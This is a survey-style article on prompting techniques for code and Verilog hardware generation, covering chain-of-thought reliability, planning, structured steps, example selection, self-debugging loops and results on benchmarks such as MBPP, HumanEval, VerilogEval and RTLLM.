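Kojima and colleagues noticed in 2022 that reasoning slightly lowered accuracy on some common-sense questions. Similar results have appeared with much newer models, so the weakness of early models doesn't fully explain them. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means in a social situation, where the literal reading is often wrong. It hurt performance on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions that depend on the scope of a word. The paper's explanation is that the model's first answer is sometimes right, and a longer chain gives it more chances to abandon that answer.

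*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went together with more failures on questions about what other people believe or intend. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the length itself caused some of them, rather than harder questions simply leading to both longer reasoning and more errors. The models also tended to start from one of the answer options and justify it. Making them reason before comparing the options helped.

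Many studies have found that accuracy rises with chain length up to a point and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work that attributes the fall to errors accumulating from step to step and finds that the best length is shorter for more capable models. The paper proposes a different cause, a limit on how much a model's attention can keep track of. Under either explanation, the extra steps that the theorems allow help only if the model can carry them out reliably.

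### Do the steps explain the answer?

A chain of thought can be a poor record of how a model produced its answer, though engineers may read it as a justification for the code that follows. Pushkin and colleagues show a case in which Llama 3.1 8B opened with a wrong answer of 16 litres, reached the correct 15, and then kept calculating until it was back at 16. The explanation can't have produced the first answer, because it came afterwards. Steps written before the answer can also mislead. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which chains drifted towards biases that the model already had or that the prompt had introduced. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a faithful and complete log of a model's thinking as the best case, and producing one as an unsolved problem. The computational argument offers some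 reassurance only for problems that a model can't solve within its layers, since it then has to write down intermediate results that it uses. On easy problems, the model may have settled on an answer before it writes the first step. A chain that describes a reset as synchronous is therefore no evidence that the module's reset waits for the clock, and an engineer still has to check this in the code or in simulation.

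## 2021-2025: Carrying the techniques over to software code

Running code can often show that it works, which a written explanation can't do. Most of the tasks on which researchers first studied prompting don't allow such a check. Self-consistency picks the answer that a model gives most often. Comparing the text of programs this way is of little use, but a script can run every candidate on the same inputs and keep one that gives the most common output. If the task comes with tests, the script can also discard every candidate that fails them.

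Code has to match an expected form more exactly than a written answer does. A person can find the number 25 in a rambling answer, but a test that calls a function by name fails if the model gave the function another name. With code, the chain of thought can also be written as comments inside the program or as a plan before it, which a programmer may want to keep as documentation.

### First results on short Python problems

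In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested Google models with up to 137 billion parameters on MBPP, a new set of 974 short Python problems, each with a one-sentence description and three tests. The models' training data included code only from web pages such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites. With a few solved problems in the prompt, the largest model solved about 60% of the test problems, where a problem counted as solved if at least one of 80 sampled programs passed all three tests. Only about one sample in six was correct. Fine-tuning on 374 problems added roughly ten percentage points.

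The choice of solved problems used as examples mattered a lot. The best set solved 60% of the problems, and many others solved far fewer. Bad sets often led to long, repetitive programs, and failed attempts sometimes used a data structure from one of the examples. Different sets also solved different problems, so counting a problem as solved if any set solved it raised the total from 59.6% to 66.4%.

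In papers on code, "example" can also mean a test such as `double(3) == 6`, which shows what a function should return but not how to write it. Austin and colleagues report that the largest model solved 43.2% of problems with no "prompt examples", 55.2% with one and 58.4% with three. Their discussion suggests that these examples were tests. With no tests, the prompt gave only the function's name, so the first test probably helped by showing how the function would be called.

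Some programs passed three tests but were still wrong. For example, one task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every passing program removed all occurrences, which the tests missed because no test string contained the character more than twice. When the team wrote harder tests for 50 problems, about 12% of the apparent solutions failed. The model also did poorly on tasks that combined several requirements, and often solved only one part.

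### Writing a plan first

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, addressed such tasks by splitting the work into two calls to the model:

1. The first prompt contains eight tasks with short plans written by people, followed by the new task. The model writes a plan for it.
2. The second prompt contains the new task and its plan. The model writes the program.

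A plan is a numbered list of commands, each naming one easy subtask. A command can be "Check if a number is prime", without the steps for checking. The plan can also contain conditions and loops.

One task asks for the nth Fibonacci number that is also prime. Without a plan, Codex copied the first five answers from the tests in its prompt and then computed Fibonacci numbers without checking whether they were prime. With a plan, it wrote a separate function to test for primes and called it on each number.

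The team compared this with a chain of thought that described the program in detailed comments. On HumanEval, the 164 Python problems that OpenAI published with Codex, accuracy was 53.9% with detailed comments and 60.3% with plans. Jiang and colleagues argue that a detailed chain is about as hard to write correctly as the program itself, whereas a plan breaks the task up. Plans helped most on the hardest group of problems, raising accuracy from 31.1% to 50.2%, compared with a rise from 65.2% to 71.2% on the easiest.

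The headline improvement of 25.4% is relative to a prompt with no examples. Ordinary few-shot prompting scored 52.6%, and planning added 7.7 points. With more than 100 extra tests per problem, the scores were 44.2% for few-shot prompting, 45.5% for detailed comments and 46.2% for plans. Much of planning's advantage therefore came from programs that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones.

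A model also has to be capable enough to write useful plans. A 13-billion-parameter version of Codex scored 34.0% without plans and 30.1% when it followed its own, but 44.9% with plans from the larger version.

### Steps written as sequence, branch and loop

When a chain of thought is written in ordinary sentences, it can be unclear which steps belong inside a loop. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore asked the model to state the input and output and then build its steps from the three basic structures of a program. A sequence runs steps in order, a branch chooses between them and a loop repeats them.

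One of their examples is a function that finds the first repeated character in a string. Slightly adapted, its steps look like this:

```
Input:  text, a string
Output: c, a repeated character, or None
1. for each character c in text:
2.     if c occurs more than once in text:
3.         return c
4. return None
```

Line 1 is a loop, line 2 is a branch, and the indentation shows what each controls. A second prompt gives the model the task and these steps and asks for the code. The example's solution is roughly this:

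```
def first_repeated(text):
    seen = set()
    for c in text:
        if c in seen:
            return c
        seen.add(c)
    return None
```

The steps and the code can give different answers. For the string "abba", the steps return "a", the first character that occurs twice, but the code returns "b", the character whose second occurrence comes first. The task's wording allows both readings. The second prompt warns the model that the steps may contain errors, but a programmer who reads only the steps would misunderstand what the code does.

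The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved on one attempt in both studies.

| What the prompt provides or asks for | Jiang and colleagues, Codex | Li and colleagues, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| Examples with finished code | 52.6 | 52.5 |
| Examples with ordinary reasoning and code | 53.9 | 53.3 |
| A short plan, then code | 60.3 | – |
| Structured steps, then code | – | 60.6 |

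In both studies, ordinary reasoning raised few-shot scores by only about one point, far less than on maths problems. Structured steps added about eight points. When Li and colleagues removed the three structures but kept the statement of input and output, ChatGPT's score fell to 55.7%. With pseudocode, which spells out more of the implementation, it scored 55.2%. With steps written by three different people, the score stayed between 59.5% and 60.6%.

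The comparison with ordinary reasoning wasn't completely even, because the baselines sampled their code at a temperature of 0.8, while the structured method sampled its reasoning steps at 0.8 and its code at zero. The lower temperature for code may account for part of the gain. The benefit was smaller in C++, where accuracy rose from 53.5% with ordinary reasoning to 57.1% with the structured method.

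### Choosing examples for code

Similar descriptions often call for similar programs, so retrieval can supply useful code as well as the right format. *AceCoder* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) searches a collection of solved problems for descriptions that share words with the new one, then picks three that aren't all alike. For a task about lowercase letters joined by underscores, the three closest programs all use the same search function, so AceCoder keeps one of them and adds a lower-ranked program that shows how to write a suitable search pattern.

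AceCoder also has the model write a few tests before the code, without running them. This helped when the task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The model listed strings in which the character was missing, occurred once or occurred twice, then wrote code that handled these cases correctly.

CodeGeeX, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 20.4% on MBPP when prompted with random examples. Choosing the examples by retrieval raised this to 24.0%, removing redundant examples to 24.9%, and writing tests first to 26.7%. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model scored 12.6%. Chain-of-thought prompting also did worse than few-shot prompting on MBPP with two smaller open models.

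Shared words are a crude guide to what helps a model. In *Large Language Model-Aware In-Context Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) let the model judge the examples. For each training problem, they took 50 candidates with similar wording and put each in turn before the problem. They scored a candidate by the average log-probability that the model then gave to the tokens of the correct program:

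score = (1/T) Σ log p(token t | example, task, earlier tokens), summed from t = 1 to T

Here T is the length of the correct program. A small retrieval model was then trained on the five best and five worst candidates to pick examples for new tasks whose solutions are unknown.

GPT-3.5 solved 20.0% of MBPP problems with no examples, 43.0% with random examples, 47.4% with those chosen by AceCoder and 50.6% with those chosen by the trained retriever. With examples chosen by an existing code encoder, which was not trained on the model's preferences, it solved 49.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from having any examples at all. The prompt without examples contained only the task description, so part of that gain probably came from the examples showing the model what kind of output to give.

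Both methods drew on fewer than 400 solved Python problems, a far smaller pool than retrieval for factual questions had used. But the training and test problems came from the same collection, so useful matches were more likely than they would be in an engineer's own work.

### Feedback from running the code

Austin and colleagues had found that short hints from a person, given over four turns, raised their model's success rate from 30% to 65%. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, replaced the person with a loop:

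1. The model writes a program.
2. A computer runs it on the available tests.
3. The model receives the results and may also explain its code line by line or trace what it thinks each line does.
4. The model revises the program, and the loop repeats until the program appears correct or ten rounds have passed.

Most successful repairs took no more than three rounds. On MBPP, the model saw one test and was scored on that test and two hidden ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

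| Feedback | Codex | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None, first program only | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Whether the program passed the visible test | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Detailed test results | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test results and the model's explanation | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Test results and the model's trace | 70.8 | 80.2 |
| The model's explanation, code not run | 64.4 | 76.0 |
| The model's trace, code not run | 66.2 | 76.4 |

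Most of the gain came from knowing whether the program had passed its tests. Explanations and traces, which are chains of thought about finished code, added little once the model had test results. They helped Codex more when the code had not been run. When Codex was asked only to judge its own programs without running them, its score fell to 57.6%, below that of its first attempts.

On translation from C++ to Python, the full loop raised Codex from 80.4% to 92.5% and GPT-4 from 77.3% to 90.4%. The model could see all ten tests that determined its score, so these gains are weaker evidence that the repaired programs work in general. On database queries, which came without tests, self-debugging raised Codex from 81.3% to 84.1% but barely helped GPT-4.

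### Doubts about examples and prompts

*Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studies only one kind of example, tests of the function to be written. Carefully chosen tests improved the pass@1 of CodeLlama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by five to six percent on average. Informative tests helped more than trivial ones. For a function that finds prime factors, 1000 was a good input and 83, which is prime, was a poor one.

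Most of Xu and colleagues' other results concern perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the correct program a higher probability. A typical single test hardly changed CodeLlama's perplexity, while the best test nearly halved it. But they also report higher perplexity on problems the model solved than on those it failed, which contradicts an assumption of their method, so the pass@1 results are better evidence.

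In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering in Software Engineering?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) repeated older methods with newer models. GPT-4o solved 90.4% of HumanEval from the task alone and 91.5% with a chain of thought. Giving the reasoning model o1-mini a chain of thought written by GPT-4o changed its score only from 93.9% to 94.1%, which was not statistically significant. By then there was little room left for improvement on HumanEval, where one percentage point is fewer than two problems.

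Running the code still helped. AgentCoder, a system in which separate model calls write tests and revise the program after a test run, reached 96.3% with GPT-4o. Without the test results and revisions, it scored 87.8%, below the plain prompt, so the rest of its prompting had no benefit on its own.

A single example still made a large difference when the model otherwise got the output format wrong. In translation from Python to Java, GPT-4o's output passed none of the tests with a plain prompt and 77.6% with one example. The evaluation required a single function, but the model often wrote a whole class around it. From Java to Python, where the plain prompt already scored 94.7%, an example made no real difference.

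Work from 2025 also found uneven benefits from written steps. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) found that simply asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowers accuracy because the model reasons from made-up information. *CodeSense* (2025) tested how well models predict what real code does. More examples helped, as did more relevant ones. Asking models to think step by step did little to help them predict the result of a single statement, but it helped some models predict values after a loop. This agrees with Sprague and colleagues' finding on tracking intermediate values.

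### Reasons to expect a gain in hardware

The feedback loop was the technique hardware researchers had most reason to copy, because compilers and simulators could already report errors and failed tests. The gain from feedback persisted with newer models and depended little on the prompt's wording. The loop would still be only as good as the testbench, as the programs that deleted too many characters show.

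Examples also looked promising because Verilog was less familiar to models than Python, and because a testbench requires exact module and port names, much as the Java evaluation required a single function. Retrieval had worked with a few hundred solved problems, a realistic number to collect even where public code is scarce. With planning, a strong general model could break up the specification and a smaller one trained on Verilog could write the module.

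The case for structured steps was weaker for circuits. Sequence, branch and loop describe a program that runs one statement after another, while the parts of a circuit work at the same time. A loop in synthesizable Verilog usually describes repeated copies of hardware rather than an action repeated over time. Steps for a circuit would have to specify what each register stores and when that value changes.

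## 2020-2024: The first prompts for hardware code

Hardware researchers took up language models slowly at first. Yang and colleagues count one paper on Verilog generation from 2020, six from 2023 and 29 from 2024. Newer models have since outperformed every system described here, so the scores are out of date. The comparisons between prompts remain more useful because they show which mistakes a prompt can prevent.

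### Fine-tuning before prompting

In *DAVE*, Pearce, Tan and Karri (2020) fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters to translate English into Verilog. They had no large collection of descriptions with matching code, so they wrote sentence templates and used a program to fill in signal names, operators and optional clauses. One resulting task was "Put the result of 'a' nand 'b' in 'c'." Each prompt placed a description between the labels "TASK:" and "RESULT:", and the model then wrote the code. The prompt contained no solved examples, because the model had learned the format from thousands of training pairs.

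DAVE answered 94.8% of the test tasks correctly. In one task, a car had four door sensors, each of which read 0 when its door was open, and a warning light that turned on when its signal was 0. DAVE correctly made the light's signal the AND of all four sensors. It also did well on most templates it had not seen in training, but it scored only 71.5% on one of them, mostly because it confused the enable and reset signals. When a prompt combined two to four tasks, accuracy fell to 52% on familiar templates and 41.2% on new ones.

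These scores come from comparing text, since Pearce and colleagues did not simulate the code. The tasks were also narrow. Each had a single expected answer, and its description named every signal the code needed except the clock.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (2022), Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned five models on real code instead of templates, using about 300 MB of Verilog from GitHub. They wrote a testbench for each of 17 problems, which ranged from a plain wire to state machines. Fine-tuning raised the average share of correct answers from 1.1% to 27.0%. The best fine-tuned model, the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen, reached 41.9%, while OpenAI's Codex scored 35.4% without extra training on Verilog.

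### How much the description spells out

Thakur and colleagues also wrote three prompts for every problem. The short prompt contained the module's header, its internal signals and a comment on its purpose. The medium prompt added comments describing the module's behaviour in terms of those signals. The detailed prompt came close to pseudocode, and for a state machine it listed the next state for each state and input. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed the testbench at the best temperature for each case.

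| Model and problems | Short | Medium | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, basic | 52.0 | 68.5 | 77.5 |
| Codex, intermediate | 17.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Codex, advanced | 15.6 | 18.4 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuned CodeGen, basic | 74.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Fine-tuned CodeGen, intermediate | 21.3 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuned CodeGen, advanced | 24.6 | 29.0 | 29.4 |

The detailed prompt raised Codex's score by 25.5 points on the basic problems and more than doubled it on the advanced ones, where the engineer who wrote the prompt had already done much of the design. Detail made less difference to the fine-tuned CodeGen. A smaller fine-tuned CodeGen solved every basic problem with the short prompt but only half with the medium one. Each group had four to eight problems, so one problem could change a score considerably.

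More detailed prompts did not overcome every weakness in a model. None of the large CodeGen model's 540 answers was correct for a shift register with feedback or for a truth table. For the shift register, the model usually failed to join the stored bits to the feedback bit.

Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023), in *VerilogEval*, built a larger benchmark from 156 problems on HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog. Many of the originals relied on diagrams, so the team rewrote them as text and cleared up ambiguities, such as whether a reset waits for the clock. For state diagrams they adopted a notation that ChatGPT had suggested:

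```
StateA (0) --1--> StateB
```

This line means that the circuit outputs 0 in state A and moves to state B when its input is 1.

The team also had GPT-3.5 write descriptions from the reference solutions, and kept a description only if a model could produce working code from it. GPT-3.5 wrote usable descriptions for 108 problems without examples. It added another 35 when given more attempts and four successful descriptions as examples. The extra attempts make it impossible to say how much the examples contributed.

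Pinckney and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 60.0% of the problems from the machine-written descriptions and 43.5% from the human-written ones. The machine-written descriptions often followed the solution line by line, which made them closer to Thakur and colleagues' detailed prompts. They covered only 143 of the 156 problems, but that explains little of the gap. Even if GPT-4 had failed all 13 of the other problems, it would have solved only about 47.5% of these 143 from the human-written descriptions.

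### Dividing up the work

In *Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023), an experienced engineer designed an 8-bit processor in conversation with ChatGPT running GPT-4. The design had to fit into about 1,000 standard cells, the ready-made blocks of a chip layout, because that was the limit for Tiny Tapeout, a shared production run.

ChatGPT wrote all of the processor's Verilog and most of its specification. The engineer divided the design into parts, such as the memory and the control unit, and generally discussed each in a separate conversation. Because the model could process only a limited amount of text and had no access to other conversations, the engineer copied the growing specification from each conversation to the next. The engineer also wrote the tests and a wrapper that connected the processor to the rest of the chip.

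The work took 125 messages, and the engineer had ChatGPT regenerate its answer 65 times. The hardest request, for the control unit's ports with comments on each, took eleven attempts, and the accepted answer still lacked some signals. Fifty-seven of the regenerations came in the first eight of the 19 topics. Blocklove and colleagues attribute the decline to the engineer's growing experience with the model, but many of the later topics were bug fixes and small updates, which may have been easier. They recommend regenerating a poor answer early in a conversation, because later answers build on it.

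The team ran test programs covering all 24 of the processor's instructions, both in simulation and on an FPGA, a chip whose logic can be reconfigured. They then sent the design for manufacture, believing it to be the first chip whose hardware code came entirely from AI. They report no tests of the finished chip. ChatGPT repeatedly failed to write plausible testbenches, and many of its attempts did not compile. The project showed that such a collaboration could work, but with one engineer, one design and no comparison, it could not show which parts of the prompting mattered.

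In *RTLLM*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted Jiang and colleagues' self-planning, in which the model plans the code before writing it, but used no examples. They first prompted the model for reasoning steps and advice on avoiding syntax errors. They then prompted it for the code, giving it the description and its full response to the first prompt.

They tested the method on 30 designs, from an 8-bit adder to a simple processor whose reference code is 518 lines long. Each model had five attempts per design, and a design counted as solved if any attempt passed its testbench.

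| Model | Prompt | Attempts with correct syntax | Designs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Description only | 55% | 10 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | With self-planning | 73% | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-4 | Description only | 81% | 15 of 30 |
| GPT-4 | With self-planning | 90% | 19 of 30 |

With self-planning, GPT-3.5 solved four more designs and still solved all those it had solved without it. GPT-4 solved five new designs but failed one it had solved without self-planning. Neither model solved the processor. Nine gains and one loss are unlikely to be due to chance, although 30 designs are too few to measure the size of the effect well.

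It is less clear that the reasoning steps caused the gain, because Lu and colleagues did not test them separately from the syntax advice. Without a plan, all five of GPT-3.5's attempts at a 16-bit multiplier had syntax errors. One declared variables where Verilog does not allow them. Lu and colleagues think the syntax advice fixed the multiplier, while the reasoning steps probably fixed a 32-bit adder that had compiled but handled its carry wrongly.

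### Examples chosen from a library

In *GPT4AIGChip*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used prompts with retrieved examples for hardware design. GPT-4 designed accelerators, circuits that speed up neural networks, in C-like code that a high-level synthesis tool turns into RTL. It often failed to follow settings in long designs, in one case producing two parallel input channels when the instructions specified four.

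The team therefore split the accelerator into modules that GPT-4 could write one at a time, and experts wrote a library of instructions with matching code. For each new module:

1. GPT-4 compares the new instruction with those in the library and picks the two most similar.
2. The prompt presents these two instructions with their code, followed by the new instruction.
3. GPT-4 writes the module, and other software checks whether it synthesizes and gives the right results.

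Fu and colleagues tested different prompts on one module, making ten attempts with each prompt. They call their measure "Pass@10", but define it as the share of attempts that compile.

| Examples in the prompt | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 |
| One | 5 of 10 |
| Two, the most similar | 6 of 10 |
| Three | 6 of 10 |
| Random instead of similar | 5 of 10 |
| The least similar | 3 of 10 |
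| With only a general description of the code | 3 of 10 |

Including any example made the largest difference. Similar examples beat random ones by only one attempt, which is too little to show that similarity mattered. Detailed instructions explaining the example's code may have helped more than similarity, since replacing them with a general description halved the number of successes.

Another result suggests that examples can supply parts of a design as well as a format. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4 two circuits that multiply matrices in different ways and asked for a third. GPT-4 combined the first circuit's method of adding up partial results with the second's method of distributing the inputs. This depended on a library that experts had written specifically for this kind of circuit, and people had to correct the connections between the finished modules.

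### The first controlled test of examples

The earlier studies had used few problems or changed several things at once. In 2024, Pinckney and colleagues tested the effect of examples across a whole benchmark. They revised the descriptions or testbenches of 14 of VerilogEval's 156 human-written problems, then ran 14 models on the full set, both with no examples and with one. The example, a circuit that adds one to its input, was the same for every problem.

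The tests used two styles of task. In code completion, the description appears as Verilog comments and the prompt ends with the module's header, so the names and types of the ports are already fixed. In specification-to-RTL, the prompt is written as a question that lists the ports, and the model writes the whole module, including the header. The table gives pass@1 in percent, from 20 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.8.

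| Model | Completion, no example | Completion, one example | Specification, no example | Specification, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 31.7 | 51.4 |
| Mistral Large | 33.1 | 42.7 | 35.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.3 | 33.0 | 39.0 | 48.5 |
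| Llama 3 70B | 39.1 | 36.5 | 43.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.7 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 19.2 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 29.0 | 27.4 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 29.3 | 37.5 | 19.5 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 12.8 | 16.8 | 26.5 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 8.7 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 21.0 | 30.3 | 22.6 | 25.6 |
| RTL-Coder 6.7B | 31.5 | 32.6 | 30.9 | 33.5 |

By the end of 2024, agents that could simulate and revise their code had already reached 94 to 95% on VerilogEval.

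Adding one example to the prompt raised the scores of 12 of the 14 models on specification-to-RTL and 11 on code completion. The average gains were about seven and five points, respectively. GPT-4 gained the most, rising from 31.7% to 51.4% on specification-to-RTL. Without an example, it had scored ten points lower on that task than on code completion, although both tasks used the same problems. With one example, it scored about 50% on both. It could evidently solve many of these problems already, and the example helped it answer in a form that passed.

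The same example lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on specification-to-RTL from 61.1% to 56.7% but raised its score on code completion by almost ten points. Engineers couldn't assume that an example that helped a model on one task would also help it on a closely related one. The two strongest models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, gained only about one point on specification-to-RTL.

Some of the small changes are probably noise. RTL-Coder, a model fine-tuned for Verilog, gained 2.6 points on specification-to-RTL at a temperature of 0.8 but lost 1.9 at zero. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo changed in the same direction at both temperatures.

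Pinckney and colleagues then added a second and third example for a few models. The results for GPT-4o and RTL-Coder changed little after the first example. Llama 3 70B improved from around 40% to nearly 50% on specification-to-RTL, but fell from around 40% to just above 30% on code completion.

### Counting ones

The first problem asks for a population count, which is the number of ones in a three-bit input. This is combinational logic and needs no clock. In the code-completion task, Llama 3 70B failed all 20 attempts when it had no example. A typical answer, slightly simplified, looked like this:

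```
module TopModule (input [2:0] in, output [1:0] out);
  reg [1:0] count;
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    count = in[2] + in[1] + in[0];
  end
  assign out = count;
endmodule
```

The addition is correct. The code fails to compile because it waits for a clock signal, `clk`, that the module doesn't have.

The first example, the circuit that adds one, consists of a header, a single `assign` line and `endmodule`. With it in the prompt, 13 of the 20 answers passed, and a typical one was:

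```
module TopModule (input [2:0] in, output [1:0] out);
  assign out = in[2] + in[1] + in[0];
endmodule
```

The arithmetic is the same as before. The example had shown the model how to write a circuit without a clock, but not how to count ones. Of the seven answers that still failed, three left out `endmodule` and four treated the output wire as a register. The second example puts a clocked register in front of the adder, so it contains logic both with and without a clock. All 20 answers passed with two examples, and all 20 passed with three.

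### Flip-flops and a copied name

The other problem asks for eight flip-flops that load a new value on each rising clock edge. The core of the solution is one line, `q <= d`, inside a clocked block. Llama 3 70B could solve this without examples, although Pinckney and colleagues report its success rate as 100% in one place and 65% in another. The table compares the two problems on the code-completion task.

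| Examples | Population count | Eight flip-flops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% or 65% |
| 1 | 65% | 5% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 failures (100%) | 0% |

The flip-flop answers typically contained the right clocked block but stopped before `endmodule`, so they didn't compile. With two examples, only the answers that wrapped the block in `begin` and `end` failed. With three, every answer wrapped the block this way and left out `endmodule`. Pinckney and colleagues suspect that the third example, a state machine with several such blocks, made the model overuse `begin` and `end` without learning how to close the module.

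That can't be the whole explanation, because the first example has no `begin` or `end`, and adding it had already cut the success rate to 5%. The model also failed to copy `endmodule`, even though every example ended with it.

On specification-to-RTL, Llama 3 70B made the opposite mistake and copied too much from the example. It solved the population count problem in 75% of attempts with no examples, but in 0% with one example. The problem calls the input `in`, but the model used the example's name, `in_`, so the testbench could not connect to the module. With two examples, the success rate rose to 100%. The naming in the second example doesn't explain this recovery, because that example also calls its input `in_`, at least in its code-completion version. The success rate on the flip-flop problem stayed at 100% throughout.

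The same prompts gave different results with other models. Llama 3.1 70B solved the flip-flop problem every time with zero, one or three examples, but failed every time with two because it mixed an English explanation into the code. Llama 3.1 405B solved both problems every time, regardless of the number of examples.

### What the examples corrected

Pinckney and colleagues also sorted the failures of three generations of Llama 70B models by error message. On specification-to-RTL, examples nearly eliminated the confusion between wires and registers in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They also greatly reduced compile errors in Llama 2, but many of its programs then failed in simulation because their logic was wrong. Code must compile before simulation can reveal faults in its logic, so fixing compile errors doesn't always raise the score.

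Llama 3.1 70B shows the same limit on the population count. Without examples, it failed every attempt, often by using a clock that didn't exist or declaring the output twice. With one example, it passed 75% of the time, and the remaining failures all came from incorrect Boolean expressions for the count. Two more examples did not raise the pass rate further.

The examples therefore reduced errors in format and Verilog idiom much more than errors in logic. This result applies to three general examples, used unchanged for all 156 problems. Examples closer to the task might also help with the logic, as Fu and colleagues' work on matrix circuits suggests, but an engineer would first need a library of suitable designs.

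## 2024-2026: Reasoning steps made for circuits

The examples that Pinckney and colleagues added to their prompts corrected format errors more often than logic errors. Chain-of-thought prompting is the obvious way to address faulty logic, but "Let's think step by step" lets the model choose the steps. That suits arithmetic word problems, because the web has many worked solutions to similar problems. It suits hardware specifications less well, because they are less familiar to the model and much of their content isn't prose.

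A specification may define a circuit with a truth table, a state diagram or a waveform, which is a chart of signal values over time. For VerilogEval, Liu and colleagues turned each waveform into a table that lists every signal at each clock transition. The model still has to work out which circuit would produce those values. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents for writing RTL, gives counters as a difficult case. A three-bit counter may wrap after 7 because it has run out of bits, or earlier because it was designed to. A waveform that ends when the count reaches 5 fits either design.

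Karnaugh maps can cause a different mistake. A Karnaugh map is a truth table arranged in a grid, with columns in the order 00, 01, 11, 10 so that neighbouring cells differ in only one input. A model that reads the columns in counting order swaps the last two, and every later step uses the wrong table.

Even a plainly worded description can contain an easily missed detail that changes the circuit. *QiMeng-CRUX* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AND gate whose second input "has a bubble", which in a circuit drawing means that the signal is inverted. A model that wrote the code directly produced an ordinary AND gate, but it got the circuit right after the description was reorganised under three headings: the module's interface, its core function and the key points to watch.

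Another problem is that the parts of a circuit operate in parallel, while a chain of thought in ordinary sentences describes events one after another. A small circuit shows what can go wrong.

### Detecting the pattern 101

The circuit reads one bit, `x`, per clock cycle. Its output `z` should be 1 in the same cycle that the final 1 of a 101 sequence arrives. Sequences may overlap, so 10101 contains two.

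A chain of thought in the style of a program might have these steps: wait for a 1, check that a 0 follows, check that a 1 follows, signal a match and start again. When it starts again, this plausible-sounding plan throws away the final 1, which could be the first bit of the next match. It also doesn't cover two ones in a row or specify when `z` changes.

An engineer would first decide what the circuit has to remember. Three states are enough, and a table then gives the next state for every state and input:

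| State | What it remembers | Next state if x = 0 | Next state if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing useful | A | B |
| B | The last bit was 1 | C | B |
| C | The last two bits were 10 | A | B |

The output rule is that `z` is 1 only when the state is C and `x` is 1. For the input 10101, the circuit behaves like this:

```
x       1 0 1 0 1
state   A B C B C
z       0 0 1 0 1
```

The last step before writing the code is to decide which parts need a clock. Only the state does; the table and the output rule are combinational logic.

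```
module detect101(input clk, input rst, input x, output z);
  localparam A = 2'd0, B = 2'd1, C = 2'd2;
  reg [1:0] state, next;
  always @(*) begin
    case (state)
      A: next = x ? B : A;
      B: next = x ? B : C;
      C: next = x ? B : A;
      default: next = A;
    endcase
  end
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    if (rst) state <= A;
    else     state <= next;
  end
  assign z = (state == C) & x;
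endmodule
```

Each written step prevents a particular mistake:

- **The list of states** fixes what the circuit stores. Without it, a model may simply count matched bits and reset the count after a match.
- **The table** forces a decision for every case. If C went to A on a 1, the circuit would miss the second match in 10101. If B went to A on a 1, it would miss the match in 1101.
- **The output rule** settles the timing. If the code assigned `z` inside the clocked block, the output would arrive one cycle late and fail the testbench.
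- **The split between clocked and combinational logic** shows where to use `<=` and where a missing case would create a latch. Two bits can encode four states, so the code needs a `default` line for the unused one.

### Interpreting tables and diagrams first

*HaVen* (2025) adds a step that rewrites the specification before a model writes any code:

1. If the description is entirely prose, it goes to the code-writing model unchanged.
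2. If it contains a truth table or waveform, a parser converts this into readable text. The layout is regular enough for ordinary software to handle.
3. If it contains a state diagram, a language model with a chain-of-thought prompt describes the diagram in concise sentences.
4. A second model writes the Verilog from the rewritten description.

The second model is fine-tuned on two datasets, one meant to fill gaps in hardware knowledge and the other to correct errors in logic. Huang and colleagues list a 7-billion-parameter HaVen model at 61.1% on VerilogEval's human-written problems and 62.2% on RTLLM. These scores combine the effects of interpretation and fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the interpretation step works better than a plain chain of thought.

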